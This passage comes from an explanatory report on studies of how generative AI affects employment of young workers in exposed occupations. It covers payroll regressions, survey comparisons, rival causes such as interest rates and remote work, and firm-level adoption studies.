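Pay has changed much less than employment. Average base pay can mislead because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, so the average rises even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship to exposure. ADP's measure excludes bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that are also highly exposed. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, so stable pay over three years doesn't show that demand for these workers is unchanged.

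### Comparing jobs within the same firm

Young people in exposed occupations may simply work for employers that had a bad few years. Technology firms, for example, employ many young developers, and higher interest rates may have hurt these firms more than others. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. For each age group they estimate

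log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

where E[y(f,q,t)] is the expected number of workers of that age at firm f in exposure fifth q in month t. The term α captures a firm's usual mix of jobs. The firm-by-month effect β captures anything that changes all of a firm's jobs in proportion, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. The coefficient of interest, γ, measures how far an exposure fifth has departed from the least exposed fifth since November 2022. The researchers use a Poisson regression, a method for counts, because many firms have no young workers in some fifths and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

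Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 50 in unexposed ones. If both numbers fall by 10%, to 90 and 45, β accounts for the whole change and γ is zero. If the exposed group instead falls to 81 while the unexposed group still falls to 45, γ is the logarithm of 81/90, or −0.105. This is a decline of 10.5 log points, or about 10%.

The method can miss effects that hit whole firms. If AI lets a call centre cut its whole junior workforce, β absorbs most of that too. The method also requires firms to employ young people in every exposure fifth, including the least exposed, which is small, so a law firm with no warehouse staff or cleaners drops out.

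The estimates were sensitive to data processing. Between the first release in August 2025 and the revision of August 2026, the researchers improved the conversion between occupation codes, began filling in missing codes and added nearly a year of data. The table shows the change for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, with the p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no true difference. The strict filter keeps only firms with at least 10 young workers in every month and a minimum total in each exposure fifth. The minimal filter requires just one.

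| Data and firms | Fourth fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, strict filter | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| August 2026 revision, strict filter | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| August 2026 revision, minimal filter | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

The estimate for the fourth exposure quintile hardly changed. The estimate for the most exposed quintile halved under the strict filter and is no longer significant, even though the raw gap had widened in the meantime. In the revised data, the most exposed quintile also declines less than the fourth. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI exposure were driving the decline, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two quintiles with confidence.

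Earlier versions of the study led with firm-adjusted estimates, which showed a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. The August 2026 revision leads with the raw estimate of 19% because, the researchers argue, it requires no modelling choices. But the raw measure still involves choices, such as which score to use, where to draw the line between fifths and how to treat missing job titles. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the earlier headline figures because it comes from a different method. The raw gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so it widened by less than the headlines suggest. Unlike the raw estimate, the firm-adjusted estimate had weakened by the time the revision changed the headline.

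In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results descriptive patterns, not causal estimates. They accept that the sensitivity of the firm-adjusted figures raises doubts about how much of the gap AI caused and how well the payroll sample represents the wider economy.

### Checking against a national survey

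The Current Population Survey is too small to settle the second doubt. It includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and its estimates for such groups often jump by 20% from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore use the American Community Survey, which is much larger but annual, and compare it with the ADP data from 2022 to 2024. In the survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth (95% confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). In the ADP sample, it grew 13.2 points less. The survey's interval includes zero, and the ADP figure is far outside it.

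Restricting the survey to full-time civilian employees, who most resemble the people in ADP's records, leaves a gap of −1.9 points, so differences in the type of worker explain almost nothing. For these employees, the table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths by sector, in percentage points.

| Sector | Share of young workers: ADP | Share: survey | Gap: ADP | Gap: survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
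| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods production | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The two sources agree closely in white-collar services, where one would expect generative AI to matter most, although the survey's interval there runs from −35.3 to −7.2. They disagree most in education, health and public administration. White-collar firms make up a larger share of ADP's data than of the national economy, but this explains little of the overall difference, most of which is within sectors. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the survey's sector shares instead of ADP's own moves the average only from about −13 to about −11.

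Part of the difference comes from the survey's weights. The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents, and adjusts the weights to match its population estimates. For 2024 it changed how it estimates immigration, which changed the weights substantially. It advised users to compare percentages rather than totals between years where possible, but the study compares totals. The revision mostly affected people who are not the householder in their home. They make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed fifth and 62% in the most exposed, and average weights fell more in the least exposed fifth. This made employment in the least exposed jobs seem to grow more slowly than it did, which narrowed the gap between the two groups in the survey.

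Counting respondents without weights widens the gap from −1.9 to −4.2 points. In education, health and public administration, it lowers the surprising figure of +24.5 to +11.2. Unweighted counts are also flawed because some kinds of people are more likely than others to be in the survey. Even if we accept them, they explain only about a fifth of the difference between the survey and ADP, leaving 8.9 points unexplained.

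The rest may reflect which firms are in the payroll sample. ADP's balanced panel contains few firms with fewer than ten employees and none founded after January 2021. If young accountants whom these firms no longer hire find work at small or new ones, the payroll data show a loss and the national survey does not. The finding would then be correct for the sampled firms, but extrapolating it to the whole country would count people who had found work elsewhere as missing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as a particular concern. They got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that test still covers only ADP's clients. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment rose by 3.1% in official payroll statistics, but it rose by 6.3% in the balanced panel and fell by 3.7% in the version with entry and exit, so neither version tracks the country well.

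The survey comparison also ends in 2024, so it cannot confirm the later growth in the ADP gap between the most and least exposed fifths, which reached about 20.5 points by mid-2026. Census Bureau administrative records show a similar pattern by age and industry, but they don't include occupations. The researchers would like monthly data on every job in the country, with the worker's age and occupation, which would show whether the missing young workers are employed somewhere else.

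## Ruling out other causes and choosing a start date

After Brynjolfsson and colleagues released their first payroll results in August 2025, critics quickly offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and others blamed over-hiring by technology firms, remote work or distortions from the pandemic. In June 2026 Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo still attributed weak entry-level hiring to a job market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. Researchers have also suggested the pandemic's damage to schooling and a 2022 change in how American firms deduct research costs from taxable profit.

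In the payroll data, young people's employment grew by about 10% in occupations less exposed to AI, whereas a general hiring slowdown should have hurt them in every occupation. The other causes are harder to dismiss because they began between 2020 and 2022 and most of them, like AI, affect desk jobs more than manual jobs. Researchers can separate their effects from AI's only where the two would differ in timing or in the occupations or ages affected.

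| Cause | When it should show | Occupations | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, easing once rates stop rising | Those that depend on borrowing, such as construction | All, though the young suffer first if firms stop hiring |
| Correction of pandemic over-hiring | From 2022 until staffing is back to normal | Software and other technology jobs | All, especially recent hires |
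| Remote work | From 2020, and lasting | Any job that people can do at home | The young, who need more supervision and training |
| Disrupted education | When the affected students start work | Jobs that rely on formal schooling | Only the affected cohorts, even as they grow older |
| Research-cost deduction | From tax year 2022 | Software developers and research staff | All |
| Generative AI | From late 2022, growing with use | Jobs whose tasks AI can take over | Probably the young, who rely more on textbook knowledge |

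### Adding controls to the payroll regression

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates, remote work and education by adding controls to their regression across occupations. For interest rates, they sorted occupations into fifths by how sensitive employment had been to past rate changes, so the regression compares occupations that are similarly sensitive but differ in their exposure to AI. The table gives the percentage-point gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026, with standard errors in brackets.

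| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Interest-rate exposure | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of job ads offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and college share together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

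Controlling for interest rates or remote work changes the gap little. Controlling for college share halves it in the main sample, where the 95% confidence interval then runs from about −19.5 to +1.3, and removes more than two thirds of it among firms present since 2021. A control removes only what it measures, so each row depends on how well its control measures the factor it stands for.

### Interest rates

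The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the timing of the entry-level slump does not fit displacement by AI. Both work for Google, where Curto Millet is chief economist, according to the introduction to the essay's web version. Google sells AI products and would benefit if the public blamed something else for the slump, which is a reason to check the argument against other people's data.

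Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an interest-rate measure that Iscenko and Curto Millet had suggested. By that measure, occupations with high interest-rate exposure, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more and narrowed the gap. The gap also appears both in occupations with below-average sensitivity to interest rates and in those with above-average sensitivity. However, the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on the production of goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The stronger evidence against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

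*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion from another source. The October 2026 version uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate unemployment risk, the probability that a worker claims benefits, in each of 22 broad occupation groups. This risk is normally lower in exposed occupations, and the gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when many of these workers could work from home. The gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Frank has a post at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which helped fund the work, so this paper is also linked to a company that sells AI.

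To see whether interest rates could account for this, they fit a series of regressions of the form

log₁₀(risk) = a·Exposure + b·Rate + c·After + d·(Exposure × Rate) + e·(Exposure × After) + other terms

*Rate* is the Federal Reserve's policy rate, and *After* equals 1 from December 2022. Researchers would normally read the coefficient e as the effect of AI. When Frank and colleagues leave out the interaction between exposure and the interest rate, e is 0.261 and highly significant. Because the outcome is a base-10 logarithm, this means unemployment risk rose by about 82% more in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one. When they include the interaction, e is −0.110 and no longer significant. The terms for exposure after ChatGPT's launch then add less than 0.001 to the share of variation the model explains.

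The gap in unemployment risk between exposed and unexposed occupations depends heavily on interest rates. In a simpler version of the model, a fully exposed occupation has 66% less unemployment risk than an unexposed one when the policy rate is zero, but only 19% less when it is 5%. Higher rates would therefore explain most of the narrowing without any role for AI.

But this regression can't establish that interest rates were the cause, either. Before ChatGPT's launch, the policy rate had been above 3% in only two months, October and November 2022. High rates and the ChatGPT era therefore overlap almost completely, and the model has very little data to separate their effects. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise an accounting of variance. It shows only that a study that uses November 2022 as its start date could mistake the effect of interest rates for that of AI.

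Unemployment claims also miss much of what the payroll study found, because the payroll gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Both findings could be correct if experienced office workers lost jobs because of the business cycle while something else kept firms from hiring newcomers.

### The pandemic boom and the tax change

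Early in the pandemic, the payroll data show that hiring fell less in more exposed occupations and fewer of their workers left, probably because so much office work could move online. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

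Their reply to the over-hiring explanation depends on this division. A correction should stop once staffing is back to normal, but the decline went on for more than three years. The gap also barely changes when they drop computer occupations from the regression, and shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms. Over-hiring therefore explains the first part of the fall better than the second. However, this argument holds only if 2018–2019 was a normal level to which employment should have returned. If demand for young office workers was already in a long decline that the pandemic interrupted, the gap would have fallen below that level anyway.

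The tax change is a more specific possible cause. Before tax year 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code let firms deduct domestic research spending, including software developers' pay, in the year they spent it. From then on, they had to spread the deduction over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that took in $1 million and paid it all to developers had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it owed tax on money it had already spent, which made developers more expensive to employ.

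The Section 174 tax change fits the timing but not the range of occupations affected. Unemployment risk also rose from early 2022 in office support, business and finance, where few workers do research. The payroll gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, although the tax change should have had its greatest effect there. Frank and colleagues present Section 174 as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. It may have contributed to the slump in software jobs, but it is a poor explanation for the whole gap.

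### Remote work

Remote work is the strongest rival explanation because it plausibly affects the same workers in the same jobs as AI. Newcomers who work from home may be harder to supervise and may learn more slowly, both of which make them a worse investment. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their code, with the largest gains for younger and newer staff.

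One study used data on 243 million new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations that rank high for remote work also tend to rank high for AI exposure (rank correlation 0.77). In separate regressions, a rise of two standard deviations in either measure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both measures enter the same regression, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

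The algebra of two correlated causes shows why a separate regression can mislead. If both measures are in standard deviations, the coefficient from a regression on AI exposure alone is

AI alone = true AI effect + correlation × true remote-work effect

Suppose AI has no effect, remote work lowers the junior share by 5 points, and the ordinary correlation between AI exposure and remote work is also 0.77. A regression on AI exposure alone would then show a fall of 3.9 points, all of it due to remote work.

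By the same algebra, a small change in the separate estimates can greatly change the joint result. If the separate estimates were −5 for both measures, the joint regression would assign −2.8 to each. If they were −5 for remote work and −3.9 for AI, it would assign the whole effect to remote work and none to AI. Random error in a score shrinks its coefficient, so the joint regression tends to assign too little of the effect to the cause that researchers measure less accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that AI exposure would have to contain an implausible amount of error to produce their result. Their simulations assume random error, though, and the errors in AI exposure scores are partly systematic, as the disagreements between rating models show.

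Lambert and Schindler also tested remote work directly. Firms and regions that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 than otherwise similar ones hired a smaller share of juniors from 2023 to 2025. This is better evidence than an exposure score, although firms that offered remote work may have differed in other ways. Lambert and Schindler limit their claim to the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI.

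Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained Lambert and Schindler's remote-work data, and the gap they had found shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points when they accounted for remote work. Young workers also fell behind in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, where remote work can't directly explain a decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied Lambert and Schindler's regression as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of new hires.

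The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. One study uses online CVs and a commercial label for how senior a job is, while the other uses payroll records and the worker's age. A 24-year-old in a job labelled senior counts as junior only in the second. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same workers, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from this choice.

Remote work may also have made it easier for AI to replace junior staff. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks. If so, the two causes worked in sequence, and there is no single way to divide the decline between them. Controlling for remote work would then remove part of AI's effect too.

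### Education as a confounder or as the channel

College share is the only control that greatly reduces the payroll gap, and its meaning is disputed. It is a **confounder** if something unrelated to AI hurt graduates after 2022. For example, students who lost months of teaching in 2020 may have arrived at work less prepared, or employers may have wanted fewer graduates of any kind. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so without the control, their difficulties would look like an effect of AI. In that case, the controlled estimate of −9 would be closer to the truth.

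The college share of an occupation is part of the **channel** if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. It is then another measure of how easily AI can do the occupation's work, and controlling for it discards much of the variation the researchers want to study. In that case, the estimate of −18 would be the better one. Researchers can't tell which reading is right from any regression on these data, because both predict that the gap shrinks when they control for college share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

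The comparison is also limited because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones. When the researchers looked only at occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in general and exposure made less difference, as would happen in a slump in graduate jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment of young workers grew overall but fell in the most exposed jobs, and the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers up to 30. A problem confined to graduates can't explain the result in these occupations.

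Frank and colleagues favour the first reading, a weak market for graduates in general. They scored courses from 3 million university syllabi by how closely their content resembled tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates of programmes with higher scores found their first jobs slightly faster, and earned slightly more if they entered exposed occupations. If AI had made such knowledge worthless, we would expect the opposite. But the associations are small, the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and students choose their own courses, so this is only modest evidence against the channel reading.

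### Why no date separates "before AI" from "after AI"

Most of these studies date the arrival of AI to November 2022, when ChatGPT's release suddenly increased public awareness and consumer use. But AI itself had been improving for years. Frank and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months after 2019 and about every three months after 2024. Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, became publicly available in June 2022, so programmers, at least, had access to AI before ChatGPT.

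Employers may also have cut hiring early in anticipation of AI, but the direct evidence for this is mixed. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. Expectations could plausibly explain an early decline, but no one has shown that they caused this one.

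Lambert and Schindler raise the opposite concern, that November 2022 may be too early for any effect on hiring. Suppose interest rates widen the gap by 1 point a quarter through 2022 and 2023, and AI widens it by 1 point a quarter through 2024 and 2025. AI's true effect by the end of 2025 is 8 points, but a researcher who measures the change from the end of 2022 will estimate 12, because that includes the 4 points interest rates added in 2023.

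One remedy is to estimate the date from the data. Frank and colleagues searched for lasting shifts in unemployment risk using a procedure that was not given ChatGPT's release date. It found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 in all five exposure groups. Only the three most exposed groups had another break, between April and June 2023, after which risk levelled off or fell. That is hard to reconcile with AI pushing people in these jobs into unemployment. The exact months are less reliable, because the procedure required at least 12 months between breaks and the April dates are exactly 12 months apart.

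Graduates' careers also changed before ChatGPT. Using online profiles, Frank and colleagues found that months before the launch, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. These classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, so the problem was wider than AI exposure. A change that coincides with the launch can also be misleading. Graduates who took exposed jobs had always found work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they seemed to take longer. The data ended in December 2024, so it left out recent graduates who were still searching. When the researchers counted only jobs found within 12 months, the class of 2023 looked much like the classes of 2017 to 2019.

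Job postings for exposed occupations also began to decline before ChatGPT's release, and they fell about as fast for senior roles as for junior ones, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York research cited by Frank and colleagues. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI hurts beginners first, though postings are an imperfect measure of hiring.

Official hiring records are less clear. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, compares industries within states by their AI exposure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises the result as a fall in early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, although Tucker's adjusted data suggest that some of the trends may have begun earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that Tucker, using a different method from theirs, also finds only a limited role for interest rates. Tucker's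 findings are valuable support for the direction of the payroll result because the hiring records cover far more than one company's clients. But few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so an immediate drop is at least as consistent with an existing trend as with an effect of AI.

Frank and colleagues note that the payroll gap also widened gradually, with no jump in November 2022, which they see as consistent with a decline that began earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the earlier decline had only returned exposed jobs to their old position, and that what followed needs a separate explanation. They too regard remote work and disrupted education as plausible contributors.

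### How much drift the result can survive

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) gives a formal way to check how large a violation of parallel trends can be before a result no longer holds. The researcher sets a limit on the drift between the groups, rather than assuming there is none, and reports every effect consistent with that limit. The limit can be based on the largest quarterly departure from parallel trends before the start date, or the researcher can extend the earlier trend and allow its slope to change only by a stated amount.

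Suppose an event study finds a gap of −18 points after 12 quarters, and the researcher allows the groups to have drifted apart, for other reasons, by up to 1 point a quarter in either direction. The total drift could be anywhere between −12 and +12 points, so the effect of AI lies somewhere in the range

−18 ± (12 × 1) = −30 to −6

AI would still have reduced employment under every drift allowed so far. The range first reaches zero when drift can be as large as 1.5 points a quarter, where it becomes −36 to 0 and AI may have had no effect. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them and make them include zero at a smaller drift.

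This exercise is still necessary when the data pass a pre-trend test, because such tests often lack power, as Roth (2022) warns in *Pretest with Caution*. In the example, a drift of 1 point a quarter would open a gap of 4 points over the year before the start date. If the estimate of that gap had a standard error of 3.6 points, as the main payroll estimate does, a conventional test would detect it only about one time in five. The same drift would add 12 points over the next 12 quarters, or two thirds of the supposed effect.

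In the payroll data, the gap was already falling before November 2022. It fell by about 13 points from mid-2020 to that month, or roughly 1.3 points a quarter, and by about 17 points from then until June 2026, or roughly 1.2 a quarter. If the earlier decline had continued at the same rate, it would account for all of the later one, and the estimated effect of AI would be about zero. A limit on the later drift based on the average earlier drift would also leave zero in the range of possible effects.

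That calculation assumes the fall after mid-2020 would have continued. If the fall was only the end of a temporary boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, and something else must have caused most of the 17 points. AI is one possible cause, along with remote work and a weaker market for graduates.

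## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

The payroll data can't show whether the employers that stopped hiring young people were the ones using AI. Studies of firms can, if researchers know which firms adopted AI and when. But firms decide whether to adopt AI, and whatever leads them to adopt it may also affect how many people they hire.

### Which firms take up AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked the AI payments of 21,559 American customers of Ramp, the card company, to employment histories from online profiles. The median firm that started paying for AI had 47 employees and had grown by 6.0% over the previous year. The median firm that never did had 27 employees and had grown by 1.6%. Venture capital funds backed 34% of the adopters and 9.5% of the rest. In a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and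 Australia, larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

The difference in growth biases the comparison because a difference-in-differences removes only fixed differences between firms, such as size. If AI had no effect and the typical adopter and non-adopter kept growing at 6.0% and 1.6% a year, the adopter's employment would still rise about 9% relative to the non-adopter's over two years. We would wrongly attribute those extra jobs to AI if we compared adopters with all other firms.

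When struggling firms buy AI to cut costs, the comparison is biased toward finding that AI reduces employment. A publisher that loses its biggest client might plan to shed a tenth of its staff and buy chatbot subscriptions in the same month so that the remaining editors can cope. Its employment would fall by 10% after adoption, and a study would wrongly attribute the fall to AI. A pre-trend test can reveal firms that were already growing fast, but it won't reveal trouble that arrives in the same month as the software. Any real sample probably contains both growing and struggling adopters, so researchers can't know the direction of the bias in advance.

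### Finding adopters through job advertisements

The best-known American estimate comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026). They use LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements that Revelio Labs collected from 281,111 firms. They searched 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They call these workers "GenAI integrators" and count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for at least one by March 2025.

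This gives 10,433 adopters. They are 3.7% of the firms but account for 16% of employment, and they average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms. Employees' descriptions of their own jobs on LinkedIn provide a check. After ChatGPT's launch, mentions of generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms, from a base of 3.1%.

Revelio assigns each job to one of seven seniority levels, using the job title and the person's career history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger treat the bottom two levels as junior and the rest as senior. Junior employment at adopters moved in line with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to the end of 2022, then fell behind, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment grew faster at adopters than at other firms over the whole decade, with no visible change around 2023.

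To remove anything that affects a whole firm, they also compare juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter. In simplified form, the regression is

log jobs(f,s,t) = α(f,t) + δ(p,s,t) + β(t) × Adopter × Junior + other terms

where f is the firm, s the seniority group, t the quarter and p the firm's industry. The term α(f,t) does the same job as the firm-by-month effect in the payroll study. The term δ(p,s,t) absorbs trends that affect juniors and seniors differently across a whole industry, such as a slump in graduate hiring at software companies. The coefficient β(t) is again about −9% after six quarters. It is roughly flat from 2018 to 2022, apart from a dip in early 2021. That is a little odd, since a rising senior line and a flat junior line should have widened the gap before 2023 too, unless most of the seniors' gain came before 2018.

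The decline came from reduced hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, relative to a base of 5.06 junior hires per quarter. That base appears to be the average for all firms in the sample, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their own junior hiring. The smaller figure also fits the employment estimate better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors per quarter comes to about 17 after six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

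Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms. Adopters had been shifting their junior staff towards exposed occupations since 2018, and by late 2022 the shift had reached 14 log points relative to other firms. By early 2025 half of it had reversed, while the same measure for senior staff kept rising. AI could have caused the reversal among juniors, but so could a correction of over-hiring.

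### Objections to the marker

The marker misses most firms that use AI. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional US central bank, reports that 78% of American firms use it, while Hosseini and Lichtinger identify only 3.7%. Their comparison group therefore includes many firms whose staff use chatbots but which never recruited anyone to install them. They expect this to pull their estimate towards zero, which is right if AI has similar effects in both groups. The estimate then describes firms that reorganise around AI, and is of little use for judging the effects of ordinary use.

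Some of the advertisements came from consultancies that install AI for their clients. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted these firms as adopters, reasonably assuming that they use the tools themselves. But the consultancies' hiring also depends on how much their clients spend on technology, which changed considerably after 2022 for other reasons. The industry terms in the regression remove only the part of that change that all firms in the sector shared.

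Timing is a bigger problem, because the two 9% estimates count a firm as an adopter in every quarter, even if it posted its first integrator advertisement in 2025. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first one, so most of the 10,433 adopters had yet to post one when the gap began to open in the first quarter of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, but they say they can't test this with their data. The firms that later recruited AI staff may equally have had something else in common in early 2023 that led them to hire fewer juniors.

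The researchers tested one such factor, interest rates. Between 2015 and 2021, adopters did not cut employment more than other firms after the Federal Reserve surprised markets with tighter policy. This test is useful, but it relies on firms' reactions to modest surprises to predict how they reacted to the much larger increases of 2022 and 2023.

Their other design avoids the timing problem by dating each firm's adoption from its first integrator advertisement. Junior employment does not diverge significantly in the eight quarters before that date. It starts to fall about two quarters afterwards and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This is their most convincing evidence, as long as AI arrived when the advertisement appeared and the firm was not going through a wider restructuring at the same time.

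### When early adopters serve as the comparison

When firms adopt AI at different dates, a standard regression with firm and period effects uses earlier adopters as part of the comparison group for later ones. If the effect of AI is still growing in the earlier adopters, the estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose AI lowers employment by 2 in the first period after a firm adopts and by 5 in the second. Firm A adopts in period 1, firm B in period 2 and firm C after the data end. Nothing else changes.

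| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Firm B | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Firm C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between periods 1 and 2, firm B loses 2 jobs and firm A loses 3. Using A as the comparison for B gives

−2 − (−3) = +1

so AI seems to have created a job at firm B. The calculation subtracts A's continuing losses as if they were the trend that B would have followed without AI. If the data contain only A and B, the standard regression averages this +1 with the correct comparison from period 1, which is −2, and reports −0.5. The true average effect over the three firm-periods with AI is −3.

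Callaway and Sant'Anna published a remedy in 2021 that compares adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted. For the group of firms that adopt in period g, the effect in a later period t is

effect(g,t) = average change from g − 1 to t among adopters in g − average change from g − 1 to t among firms that have not adopted by t

In the example, adoption's effect on firm A is −2 in period 1 and −5 in period 2, and its effect on firm B is −2 in period 2. The period 2 estimates depend on firm C, the only firm that has not adopted by then. In real data, the comparison group also shrinks as more firms adopt, and estimates for the longest periods after adoption are based on few firms.

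The correction can change the estimates in practice. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, studied publicly listed firms around the world. Adopters' annual employment growth was 1.4 percentage points lower with the standard regression and 1.0 point lower with a related correction for staggered adoption.

The remedy corrects an arithmetic mistake, but firms still choose when to adopt. It also assumes that firms do not change their behavior in anticipation of adopting, so if Hosseini and Lichtinger are right that employers cut junior hiring before the technology arrives, the estimated effect will be too small.

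### What spending records add

Ramp's records show when a firm starts paying for AI and how much it spends. Kharazian and colleagues date adoption from the first of three consecutive months with at least $100 of AI spending, which leaves out one-off experiments by employees. They divide adopters by monthly AI spending per employee over the first three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, paid $33.67 on average, and the others paid $2.78.

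Their results show how much the choice of comparison group matters. The table gives the average difference in total employment over the first two years after adoption.

| Adopters | Compared with firms that never adopted | Compared with similar spenders that adopted later |
|---|---|---|
| Light spenders | +6.5% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Heavy spenders | +12.6% | +10.2% |

For light spenders, selection seems to account for the whole gain. In all 11 pre-adoption months tested, their employment differed significantly from that of firms that never adopted, but it did not differ significantly from that of later adopters in any of those months.

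Employment still grew more at heavy spenders than at later adopters, and heavy spenders' entry-level employment rose by 12.0%. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the results run against predictions of broad job loss. All three work for Ramp or Revelio Labs, which supplied the data. There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the growth. Heavy spenders already differed from later adopters in 3 of the 11 earlier months. By the 24th month, their employment was about 57% ahead, though with wide margins of error. Yet these firms averaged 27 employees and so spent only roughly $900 a month on AI at the start. It seems more likely that many were start-ups about to expand, perhaps because they had just raised money, and bought AI as they grew.

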